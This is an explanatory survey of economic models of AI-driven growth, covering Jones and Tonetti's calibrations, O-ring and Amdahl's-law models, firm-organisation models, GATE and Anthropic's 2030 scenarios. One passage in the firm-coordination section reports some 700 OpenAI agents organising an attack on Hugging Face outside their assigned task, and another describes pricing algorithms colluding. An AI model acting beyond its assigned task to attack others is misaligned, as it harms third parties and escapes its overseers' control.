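The May figures are from Jones's slides for a Stanford talk. In the slow calibration, income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than under constant growth. The figure was 19 percent in the January version and 15 percent in the May slides, so revisions have changed it little. The fast path is much less stable, because small changes in the inputs compound when growth is accelerating. Income in 2050 is 7.4 times the constant-growth level in the March version and 23.5 times in the May slides.

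In the slow calibration, the three cases look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth data in the coming decades which one the economy is in. In the version that Jones and Tonetti presented in February, infinite income was about two centuries away even with full automation, according to Balsinde's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

Part of the slow calibration's acceleration comes from an assumption about human improvement, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent by judgement. To match a baseline of −0.1 percent, other TFP growth then has to be −0.6 percent a year, and they let this drag fade to zero. Once it has gone, growth is 0.6 points higher even without the feedback. Growth in this calibration rises by only 0.9 points by 2080, so the fading drag could account for much of the increase.

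In the fast calibration, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. With the same initial growth and the same Φ, the one-line equation for technology would reach infinity after only 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because the tasks people still do hold back growth until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, which did not happen. It makes more sense to read its dates as the number of years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers have. If that began now, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

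### The evidence for a low elasticity

A low σ keeps these gains small and slow. Jones and Tonetti support it first with studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found an average elasticity of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young 0.4 to 0.5. These figures should be upper limits for σ. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks as well as change the mix of tasks, so capital and labour replace each other more easily than one task replaces another. But the figures do not show how far below them σ is, and Nordhaus's estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, 0.66 and 1.08, are higher than most of them.

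The second piece of evidence is the share of private business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, this share would have grown as computing became cheaper.

The fall supports a σ below 1, but not necessarily one as low as 0.3. Suppose computing has become 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other inputs since 2000. With a fixed set of tasks, a drop from 4.3 to 3.0 percent over 25 years implies a σ of about 0.85, while a σ of 0.3 would have cut the share to about 0.8 percent. Computers also took over new tasks, which would have kept their share up, so the true σ is probably below 0.85. How far below depends on how many tasks they took over, which is the quantity ChatGPT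 estimated.

Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that shows how σ and the measured automation rate together determine the outcome:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

In the slow calibration, human improvement (h) is 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate (x) is 1.7 percent, and total output growth (g) is 3 percent. With σ at 0.3, Φ is about 0.98, close to the exact value of 0.95. Raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, enough for an explosion, while lowering σ to 0.2 reduces Φ to about 0.88. If σ stays at 0.3 but the automation rate is half the measured rate, Φ falls to 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3 percent a year, lower than today's. Errors in ChatGPT's estimates could therefore change the forecast as much as the choice of σ does.

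Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.2 in a later version of the paper, according to a July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor. That version's fastest scenario still reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, as in the May slides.

### Whether AI breaks with past automation

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger argues that past machines did one job each, so every new task needed its own invention, but that about a decade ago AI began to apply what it learned from one task to others. The historical data could hardly show this change because they end between 2017 and 2023.

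His forecast depends on robots, which he expects to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. The slow calibration implies that machines will not reach that level until the 2040s or later, and he thinks this difference explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. As evidence for the earlier date, he cites measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks. He argues that this trend will extend to physical work, where the main obstacles are now ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training.

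Those measurements are good evidence against projecting the old automation rate onto office work. They are much weaker evidence about physical work such as rewiring a building, and at a low σ the work that machines cannot do matters most. If AI took over all cognitive work within ten years but robots took another thirty to take over physical work, the economy would get the one-time gain from the formula, but further large gains would come only once robots could do the physical work.

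The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but this is true only of the limits that labour imposes. He expects energy to hold growth back after 2030, and if energy is as hard to replace as Jones and Tonetti assume tasks are, a low σ would still cap output.

Dominic Coey criticises the model's structure more than its speed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), a March response to the January version, he wrote that there was nothing particularly "AI" about the model and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years earlier. He suggests several changes.

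One objection concerns the direction of research. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all the tasks they can do. In reality, a company that removed the last bottleneck in an industry could earn enormous profits, so researchers would concentrate on the bottleneck tasks. This objection is serious because weak links slow growth only while they remain weak. But automating these tasks could still be slow, since some may have stayed human because decades of well-funded research failed to automate them. In his May slides, Jones mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a robot car race in 2005.

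Coey also doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay constant. AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If research spending had to grow by 2 percent a year instead of 3 to keep ideas growing by 1 percent, Φ in the model's slow calibration would rise from 0.95 to 1.43 and growth would eventually explode. Nobody has yet measured whether AI has changed the required growth in research spending across the economy, and Coey says the evidence so far is anecdotal.

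The model also assumes that machines never make a person better at a task. In the model, a nurse with an AI monitor is no better at nursing, although she may earn more because other tasks have become cheaper. Coey points out that people often use AI as a partner on work they still do themselves. If this partnership made people improve at their tasks by 1 percent, rather than 0.5 percent, for each 1 percent increase in ideas, Φ would rise to about 1.12. Long-run growth under incomplete automation would also be higher, since it depends on how fast people improve at the tasks they keep.

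He also proposes adding digital workers, a separate input that companies could accumulate by investing in AI. Because machines in the model can already replace people completely in a task, digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do the tasks at which machines are now poor. Coey notes that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI that improves itself has no special role. Davidson and co-authors' model of linked research fields does separate them.

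Coey concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. His suggested changes and the blogger's faster timetable mostly raise growth, so the slow calibration is best read as a forecast of what happens if AI automates work at the historical pace.

### Slow benefits and fast damage

In his essay, Jones says it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. But US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Even a roughly 100-million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1970s did not change that rate. Jones suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next one needed to maintain 2 percent.

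Even so, he predicts in his May slides that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Weak links also make an economy easier to damage than to improve. If an essential task receives 2 percent of income and σ is 0.3, making machines infinitely productive at it raises output by 0.9 percent. Cutting the amount of the task that gets done by 90 percent, with no time for the economy to adjust, lowers output by about half. Jones's examples of such damage are a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The damage could come as soon as AI is good enough at one skill, such as software engineering, while the large economic gains require machines that can do almost everything. Jones thinks it would be easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, about $100 billion a year, on making AI safer.

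## Models of jobs and firms

Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy as a chain of essential tasks, but employers rarely buy single tasks. They hire people for jobs and organise the jobs into firms. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. But Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a lawyer freed from reviewing documents might spend the time on strategy and serve clients better, or there might be less work for lawyers.

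### Jobs whose parts multiply

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled production in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time, the whole job goes right only 35 percent of the time, because the success rates multiply.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a step, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining steps and does them better. Suppose the worker has ten hours for the ten steps, and doubling the time spent on a step halves its failure rate. If a machine takes over one step and fails at it as often as the worker did, the job's success rate still rises from 35 to 39 percent, because the worker spends 11 percent more time on each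 of the other nine. If machines take over nine steps and fail at each 1 percent of the time, the worker can spend all ten hours on the last step, and the job succeeds 90 percent of the time.

Because the success rates of steps multiply, firms also adopt machines in bursts. Suppose a product needs two steps that each succeed half the time, and a working product sells for $100. An average attempt is worth $25. A machine that makes one step perfect raises this to $50, and a second machine that perfects the other step raises it to $100. If each machine costs $30 per attempt, a firm would buy both machines but not just one. Machines can therefore improve smoothly for years without being bought, until firms suddenly buy several at once.

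Gans and Goldfarb also find that wages can rise under partial automation, because better machines make the remaining human steps more valuable. Measures that add up a job's exposed tasks therefore overstate how many workers AI will displace. How many workers firms keep also depends on whether customers buy more of a service when it gets cheaper or better.

A Stanford Digital Economy Lab working paper, *Workflows and Automation*, reaches a similar result through learning. Doing one task often makes a person better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few of a group of related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more. Pamela Mishkin's email and the video call that followed it are an example of such related tasks.

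These models can explain a long delay followed by a jump, but the jump is limited. In the ten-step example, output can rise at most 2.9-fold, because no success rate can exceed 100 percent. Gans and Goldfarb's model also takes the quality of the machines as an input, so it cannot predict when the jump would come or whether another would follow.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer design, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit for speed. If a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

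1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). A small study from 2013 found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time looking at scans, according to Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*. Software that read every scan instantly would let them handle at most 56 percent more cases.

In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Verschuere and Cameron apply the law to the US economy. For each kind of work, they estimate "workflow completeness", the share of tasks that AI can complete from start to finish. The last two columns of the table below follow from the formula.

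| Kind of work | Share AI can complete | Speed-up if AI does its share ten times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 12% | 1.12 times | 1.14 times |
| Information, technology and finance | 68% | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| Customer service | 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |

Verschuere and Cameron treat these shares as permanent because they think better software cannot do the remaining physical work, satisfy regulations or maintain relationships. This assumption largely determines their result. Raising the share from 75 to 90 percent would raise the limit from 4 times to 10 times, and raising it to 99 percent would raise the limit to 100 times. Capable robots could completely change the figure for construction, and a new law on who may sign a diagnosis could do the same for parts of medicine.

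They also separate four speeds: how fast AI becomes able to do a task, how fast firms give workers the tools, how fast firms redesign work around them, and how fast AI moves from helping workers to replacing them. They think redesign determines productivity and lags far behind the supply of tools. In their model, AI adds about $1.5 trillion to yearly US output within five years and $2 trillion in the longer run, and eliminates about 20 million jobs. The five-year gain is roughly 5 percent of US output, or 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. The extra growth then fades as each industry nears its fixed limit, so the model cannot produce explosive growth.

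Verschuere and Cameron say their measure explains about 70 percent of the differences in productivity gains between sectors since 2022. This is a correlation, and productivity in sectors such as information and finance could have grown faster for other reasons. Verschuere and Cameron disclose that they work for a trading firm that may hold positions in AI companies.

### Competence and coordination

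Amdahl's law takes the organisation of work as given. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, let firms choose their size and their mix of people and AI. Every worker in their model, human or AI, has two kinds of ability: competence, which is skill at particular tasks such as coding or writing, and coordination, which is the ability to work well with others.

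In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L · e^(1.75·m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1),

where L is the firm's competence and c is its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals, which keeps rising with size as long as c is below 1. The best size for a firm is therefore 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. It is 6 workers when c is 0.75, about 17 when c is 0.9, and 174 when c is 0.99. When c is above 1, every extra worker makes the others more productive, and the firm has no best size.

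Competence multiplies output by the same factor at every firm size, so it does not affect how large a firm should be. Competence, L, is a harmonic mean of skill scores, which gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing therefore has a competence of only 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 in both skills would beat either specialist on an individual test, but a team of these AIs would produce less than an equally well-coordinated human team, so benchmarks that compare one model with one person don't show which team would produce more.

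The model assumes that the supply of people is fixed, while firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like at a constant price. It also assumes that the threat of a rival entering keeps profits at zero, even when one firm serves the whole market.

Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in one direction at a time. When AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing but no better at coordinating, the best size for an AI firm stays at about seven copies. Human specialists form their own teams in a small separate market, and human coordinators move to AI firms, where they earn more than the specialists. If AI coordination rises above 1 instead, production in a large market moves into a single giant AI firm, and some human coordinators lose their jobs.

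The effects on employment can be gradual or sudden. In one example, firms mix people and AI, and they gradually cut the number of specialists from 4.6 to zero as AI competence rises from 3 to 3.3. In another, people and AI work in separate firms, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, well short of 1. AI firms then become cheaper than human firms, every human firm closes, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

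The change in the second example is sudden partly because all the human firms have the same costs. In a real economy, AI would overtake different firms at different times. The model also doesn't include time, so "sudden" means that a small change in AI ability has a large effect, and that small change could take years. Output need not jump when employment does, because AI firms and human firms have equal costs at the switching point, so replacing one with the other saves almost nothing at first.

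Better coordination raises output, but by less than one might expect from imagining a giant firm. In the example's formula, raising AI coordination from the human average of 0.78 to 1 roughly doubles output per copy. Raising it further to 1.05 would double output per copy again in a firm with a million copies.

Reinvestment, which Imas and colleagues do not model, would have a larger effect. Suppose AI firms could turn output into more copies at a constant cost. With coordination below 1, growth would be steady, because the economy would add more firms of the best size. With coordination above 1, growth would eventually follow the one-line equation for a singularity, with φ equal to c − 1. At a coordination of 1.05 and initial growth of 30 percent a year, output would become infinite after about 67 years. This requires a market large enough to buy everything and a supply of chips and power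 that never gets more expensive, both of which are hard to believe at that scale. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition and limited capacity to prevent a "firm singularity".

Current AI seems to be below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Toby Ord that output rises with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce three to five times as much. They warn that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. In September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents working for longer. But in July about 700 OpenAI agents organised an attack on the company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure because it was not the assigned task, but it also shows that large groups of agents can work together.

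The model predicts that AI with high competence and poor coordination will make firms smaller. This is consistent with evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar firms of the same age and have fewer layers of management. However, firms that choose to build around AI may also differ in other ways.

### Firms as hierarchies of problem solvers

Imas and colleagues reduce coordination to a single number. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) instead models how a firm divides work among people who differ in how much they know. The less knowledgeable become workers, who attempt every problem first, and the more knowledgeable become solvers, who help only when a worker gets stuck.

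Suppose a worker can solve 60 percent of problems, and each request for help takes a tenth of a solver's time. If 25 workers each face one problem, ten get stuck, and their requests keep one solver fully busy. If the solver can handle 90 percent of problems, the 26 people solve 22.5 problems together, compared with 15.9 if they worked separately. If workers could solve 80 percent of problems, one solver could support 50 of them.

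Ide and Talamàs model AI as a supply of identical agents. They first consider autonomous AI, which can do anything a person in the model can do. The direction of its effects on firms depends on the agents' level of knowledge.

| | Basic AI (knows as much as a worker) | Advanced AI (knows as much as a solver) |
|---|---|---|
| Where people move | The best workers become solvers | The weakest solvers become workers |
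| Firms | Smaller, less productive, less decentralised | Larger, more productive, more decentralised |
| Most knowledgeable people | Gain | Gain |
| Least knowledgeable people | Lose | Gain |

With basic AI, the best solvers leave their human teams and supervise cheap AI workers instead. The best human workers take over the vacant solver jobs, so the human teams are left with less knowledgeable workers and solvers. The workers get stuck more often, so each solver can support fewer of them. With advanced AI, former solvers become workers. These workers rarely need help, so teams grow, and the least knowledgeable people get good advice cheaply.

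Firms can thus become less productive while the economy as a whole gains. Total output cannot fall in this competitive model, because everyone could ignore the AI and organise as before. Falling productivity inside firms would be poor evidence that AI had failed.

If AI can give advice but cannot work alone, total output is lower than with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable people gain most, because AI helps them without competing for their jobs. Ide and Talamàs use this distinction between the two kinds of AI to explain why experiments with AI assistants find the largest benefits for weaker workers, while data from firms suggest that AI favours the highly skilled.

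Their model compares the economy before and after AI arrives, with fixed amounts of AI knowledge and compute, so it doesn't show how AI affects growth. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, who created the original theory of knowledge hierarchies, comes closer to addressing growth in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), which examines what happens when there is more compute than work for it to do.

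His answer depends on how much it costs to turn a messy need into a problem AI can attempt, including describing the problem, supplying data and checking the result. Suppose solving a problem is worth $1 and AI succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, so an attempt is worth 80 cents on average. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, entrepreneurs keep preparing new ones until all the compute is in use, and compute earns the other 50 cents. If preparation costs 90 cents, nobody prepares new problems. Spare compute earns nothing, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and building more data centres adds no output.

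If every problem still needs a person, the number of people limits output. When people alone solve 60 percent of their problems, even free and perfect AI could raise output by only two thirds, by solving the other 40 percent. The aggregate models assume that there is always useful work for extra machine workers, and Garicano's simple model shows how that assumption could be wrong.

### Messy jobs

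Garicano thinks many jobs will still need people even after AI can do most of the tasks involved. He argues this in *The task is not the job*, a post on his blog Silicon Continent, and in a formal model with Li and Wu. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as two tasks that can be separated at a cost. If the cost is low, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over one task and leaves the person with a smaller job. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and AI helps the person do the whole job.

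Travel agents had a weak bundle because booking flights was easy to separate from giving advice. US employment of travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000, but the average weekly earnings of those who remain have risen from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average. Accountants have a stronger bundle. A 2013 study put their chance of automation at 94 percent, yet the US government expects their number to grow by 5 percent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping clerks falls by 6 percent.

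Garicano gives several reasons why the tasks in a job stay bundled together. A routine customer call may turn into a delicate one, and switching between AI and a person halfway through is expensive. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. If AI drafts an audit and a person signs it, it is hard to tell who caused a mistake, so clients want one person to be responsible for the whole audit.

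Garicano thinks managers have a further protection. Contracts never cover everything, and when an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day, someone must decide who waits. People accept such decisions from someone they can blame, fire or sue. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he concluded that productivity would still rise, but that jobs based on authority and relationships would cap the gains. He expects faster growth in societies that reorganise more easily.

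That forecast gives a direction but no growth rate. The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the software available to accountants so far could not do most of their work. Garicano himself describes an autonomy threshold. Better AI makes workers more valuable as long as someone must check its work, but the price of the service collapses once no one has to.

Firms can also change how they divide tasks into jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that gradual technical progress can considerably change what people do at work, even though firms save very little by adjusting job boundaries. A period of frequent reorganisation may therefore add little to growth. Larger reorganisations happen abruptly, for instance when standard interfaces make it easy to hand work over.

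New firms can avoid much of the difficulty that existing companies face in reorganising. Garicano gives the example of Base44, a company whose founder hired no employees and had AI write 90 percent of the code for its user interface. It attracted 250,000 users within six months, and the software company Wix bought it for $80 million. If firms like this can take customers from older ones, the difficulty of reorganising will slow growth less than Garicano expects. Taking customers from older firms is easier in software than in hospitals or construction.

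### AI agents as buyers, sellers and firms

The models so far assume that people own the firms and make purchases themselves. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what could change when AI agents buy, sell and negotiate on people's behalf.

In standard theory, nobody in a competitive market can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This depends on buyers choosing what they want. An AI agent that buys for a person may misjudge their preferences, because no one can spell out every preference in advance. Such mistakes have little effect on market prices if they are random and independent and each buyer makes up a small part of the market. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If millions of them favour the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want, and firms produce the wrong things.

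Competition between sellers can also fail. In laboratory simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Later experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues found the same, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence of such collusion among German petrol stations. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to discover that cutting prices would raise their profits. Collusion would let sellers keep more of AI's cost savings and would probably reduce output, but these studies do not measure the effect on growth.

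Results on bargaining and cooperation are more encouraging. Yuan Deng and colleagues found that language models bargain roughly as game theory predicts for two parties who take turns making offers. Andreas Haupt and colleagues found that AI agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts. In theory, programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate in situations where people would have reason to cheat. But each owner may want an agent that is slow to compromise, and two such agents may fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both owners.

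Hadfield and Koh expect AI to weaken the limits on firm size, as in the model that Koh later built with Imas and Legg. They add that an AI firm collects data as it produces, uses the data to improve, and can copy each improvement to all its agents. *Data-Driven Automation*, which Koh wrote with Maryam Farboodi and Anchi Xia, builds on this loop and is the only model here that produces explosive growth directly. But the last stretch towards full automation is slow, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. For example, it might halve between years 10 and 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. Wages in the model stagnate in the long run.

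Hadfield and Koh leave growth to other economists and spend more time on the legal system. Courts, company registers and licences exist for people and corporations, but AI agents have no equivalent. One option is to make a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does, although they may be unable to foresee or control it. Another is to let agents own assets and be sued in their own name, which would remove one of Garicano's reasons why only people can hold authority. If the law instead required a person to approve each transaction, and approval took 1 percent of the original time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 100.

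## Two models that readers can run: Epoch AI's GATE and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Most of the models so far exist only as equations in papers, but two others come with websites where anyone can change the assumptions and see how the results change. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, released GATE in March 2025. It models the world economy over several decades, starting from the computing power that AI needs. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, followed in September 2026 with a model of the US economy up to 2030. Neither organization is a detached observer, since Epoch AI works entirely on AI and Anthropic sells it.

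### GATE's loop from investment to output

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for a model that joins the economy to a physical system, in this case computing. Each year the economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware, research on hardware and research on software. The last three add to "effective compute", the number of operations that AI chips can perform, adjusted for better software. Software that halves the operations a computation needs doubles the effective compute of every existing chip, while better hardware helps only new chips.

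Effective compute can be used to train AI to do more kinds of task, or to run trained AI as "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do. These workers add to human labour and so raise output, which pays for the next round of investment.

| GATE setting | Default | Range users can choose |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion a year | $105–115 trillion |
| Spending on compute hardware at the start | $200 billion a year | $50–800 billion |
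| Operations per year from $1 of hardware | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
| Highest possible value of the same figure | 10²³ | 10²¹–10²⁵ |
| Training needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 operations | 10³³–10⁴¹ |
| Tasks already automated | 10% | 5–20% |
| σ between tasks | 0.6 | 0.17–0.83 |

The largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 operations. At the default settings, new automation begins when AI reaches the equivalent of about 10^30.5 operations. Each further tenfold increase automates another 15 percent of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Running an AI for longer can replace some of the training. Using 100,000 times more computing on a task has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger.

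The figure of 10^36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra's comparisons of AI with the human brain and with evolution. Nobody has measured it, and users can vary it by a factor of 100 million.

The chips for one digital worker cost more for harder tasks, from a tenth of a cent for the easiest to $1 million for the hardest at the starting price of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier paper put a full human equivalent at $15,000. Research lowers these costs by improving software efficiency, which initially grows by 70 percent a year, and hardware efficiency, which initially grows by 27.5 percent. Doubling research spending speeds up either kind of progress by only about 10 percent, and each doubling of software efficiency slows further software progress by about 20 percent.

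Since σ is below 1, the tasks still left to people limit output. With unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks and the same stock of ordinary capital, output would double if the displaced workers stayed idle and roughly triple if they all moved to the remaining tasks. In GATE's default setting they all move at once, but users can choose a setting in which none do.

### Why GATE spends so much, so early

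In GATE, a single planner takes the place of companies and markets. The planner knows how automation will unfold and chooses the investments that give people the most valuable consumption over time. Epoch AI reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. By comparison, the Stargate project announced by OpenAI and its partners was worth $500 billion. The planner invests so heavily because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of that work.

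Adjustment costs are the main brake on this spending. A chip factory takes about two years to build, and its suppliers cannot expand overnight either, so compute costs more when the economy buys it faster. If x is the amount of new compute bought in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its normal cost by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / (8x).

Expanding the stock of chips by 10 percent in a year raises the price per chip to 1.3 times normal. Doubling the stock raises it to 10 times normal, and quadrupling the stock raises it to 100 times. Doubling the stock of ordinary capital in a year raises its price to only 1.5 times normal. About 30 percent of compute also wears out each year, so many new chips only replace old ones.

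At GATE's starting values, raising hardware spending from $200 billion to $25 trillion would buy only about four times as much new compute. The planner accepts such a high price because, in the model, full automation is certain to arrive and everyone will share the benefits. A company that doubted either point would invest much less.

### GATE's results and its critics

In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year. Even with modest returns to research, the model's economy acquires enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

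In GATE's default scenario, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. This figure startled the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, whose subtitle asks whether GATE's builders are "hallucinating". The figure depends on enormous early investment that the model's planner makes but nobody made in reality, so it is better read as what a perfectly informed planner could achieve than as a forecast for next year. The economist Ben Golub was more favourable in a review that Epoch AI published, and praised how GATE connects AI to investment across the whole economy.

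Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One makes it undervalue research, by a default factor of 8. The other makes it unsure whether automation will stall before every task is automated. Automation never stalls in the model, however, because Erdil and colleagues assume that enough computing will eventually automate every task. GATE therefore cannot test whether full automation will happen, though it can help estimate when it might.

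Epoch AI also warns that GATE's settings are very uncertain and that the model omits possible data shortages and laws that reserve some work for people. GATE treats physical and mental tasks alike. It has no wages, prices or interest rates, so nobody can check it against financial markets.

They also warn that moving data between chips could become a bottleneck, which could undermine the automation path. Work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggests that the time this takes could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Even with software at its default ceiling and AI running for as long as GATE allows, full automation would need a training run of about 10³⁰ operations, which is within that range.

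GATE cannot produce a singularity in the strict sense, because it holds TFP constant. AI in the model never speeds up science outside computing. If it did, future consumption would be unbounded under many settings, which is hard to handle in a model whose planner maximises consumption. Erdil and colleagues think this omission may make GATE's growth estimates too low.

Even with constant TFP, GATE could still produce a singularity if it had no ceilings on hardware, software and the heat that computers can release. In a fully automated economy, 1 percent more output pays for 1 percent more spending on chips and on research. At the default settings, the extra research eventually makes hardware 1.8 percent more efficient and software 0.4 percent more efficient. Together with the extra chips, this gives the economy about 3.3 percent more digital workers. With 1 percent more ordinary capital as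 well, output rises by about 2.5 percent. Each round of growth would therefore be larger than the one before, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration.

The ceilings eventually stop this process, but they allow a 100,000-fold improvement in hardware and a 10,000-fold improvement in software. Growth can therefore be extremely fast for years before it levels off. The true ceilings depend on physics and computer science, and Erdil and colleagues describe their software limit as highly speculative.

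### The Anthropic Institute's five inputs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines what different views about AI imply for the US economy by 2030. Its scenarios are not predictions, and it assigns them no probabilities.

They divide each task, such as reviewing contracts, into instances, such as reviewing one contract. AI can therefore take over some instances of a task while people continue to do the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, between any two instances is 0.5, including between an AI's review of one contract and a lawyer's review of another.

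The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4 percent of them, and AI affects only these jobs. The rest work in occupations such as construction, cleaning and transport. The cognitive group is broad enough to include schoolteachers and nurses. However, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the model, gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that displaced programmers could move into.

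Users set five facts about AI:

- the share of all work that AI can affect, weighted by pay
- how often people and firms actually use AI for that work
- how much more productive AI makes it
- how much of the AI-assisted work AI does by itself
- how many new human tasks appear for each task that AI takes over

The first three almost reproduce Acemoglu's formula. Multiplying them by each other and by labour's 60 percent share of income gives roughly the gain in TFP. In mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of work, and people used it for about a tenth of that, so it performed only 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own AI, Claude, and the one-tenth figure draws on Census Bureau surveys of firms.

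Two kinds of friction slow the economy's response. The first is in the supply of capital, which rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in its rental price, so owners of capital earn more when AI raises demand for it. The second is in the job market, where displaced cognitive workers must search for jobs in other occupations. In normal times, searching outside their own group is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it. Cognitive wages also fall slowly. Each year they close half the gap to the level that would employ everyone, and firms lay off workers in the meantime.

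### Three scenarios for 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | | |
| Work that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
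| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
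| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. Anthropic puts US GDP in 2030, in 2025 prices, at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. The scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so today's statistics cannot show which of them, if any, the economy is following. Moll and Imas use these scenarios in their analysis of growth.

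### The substantial scenario step by step

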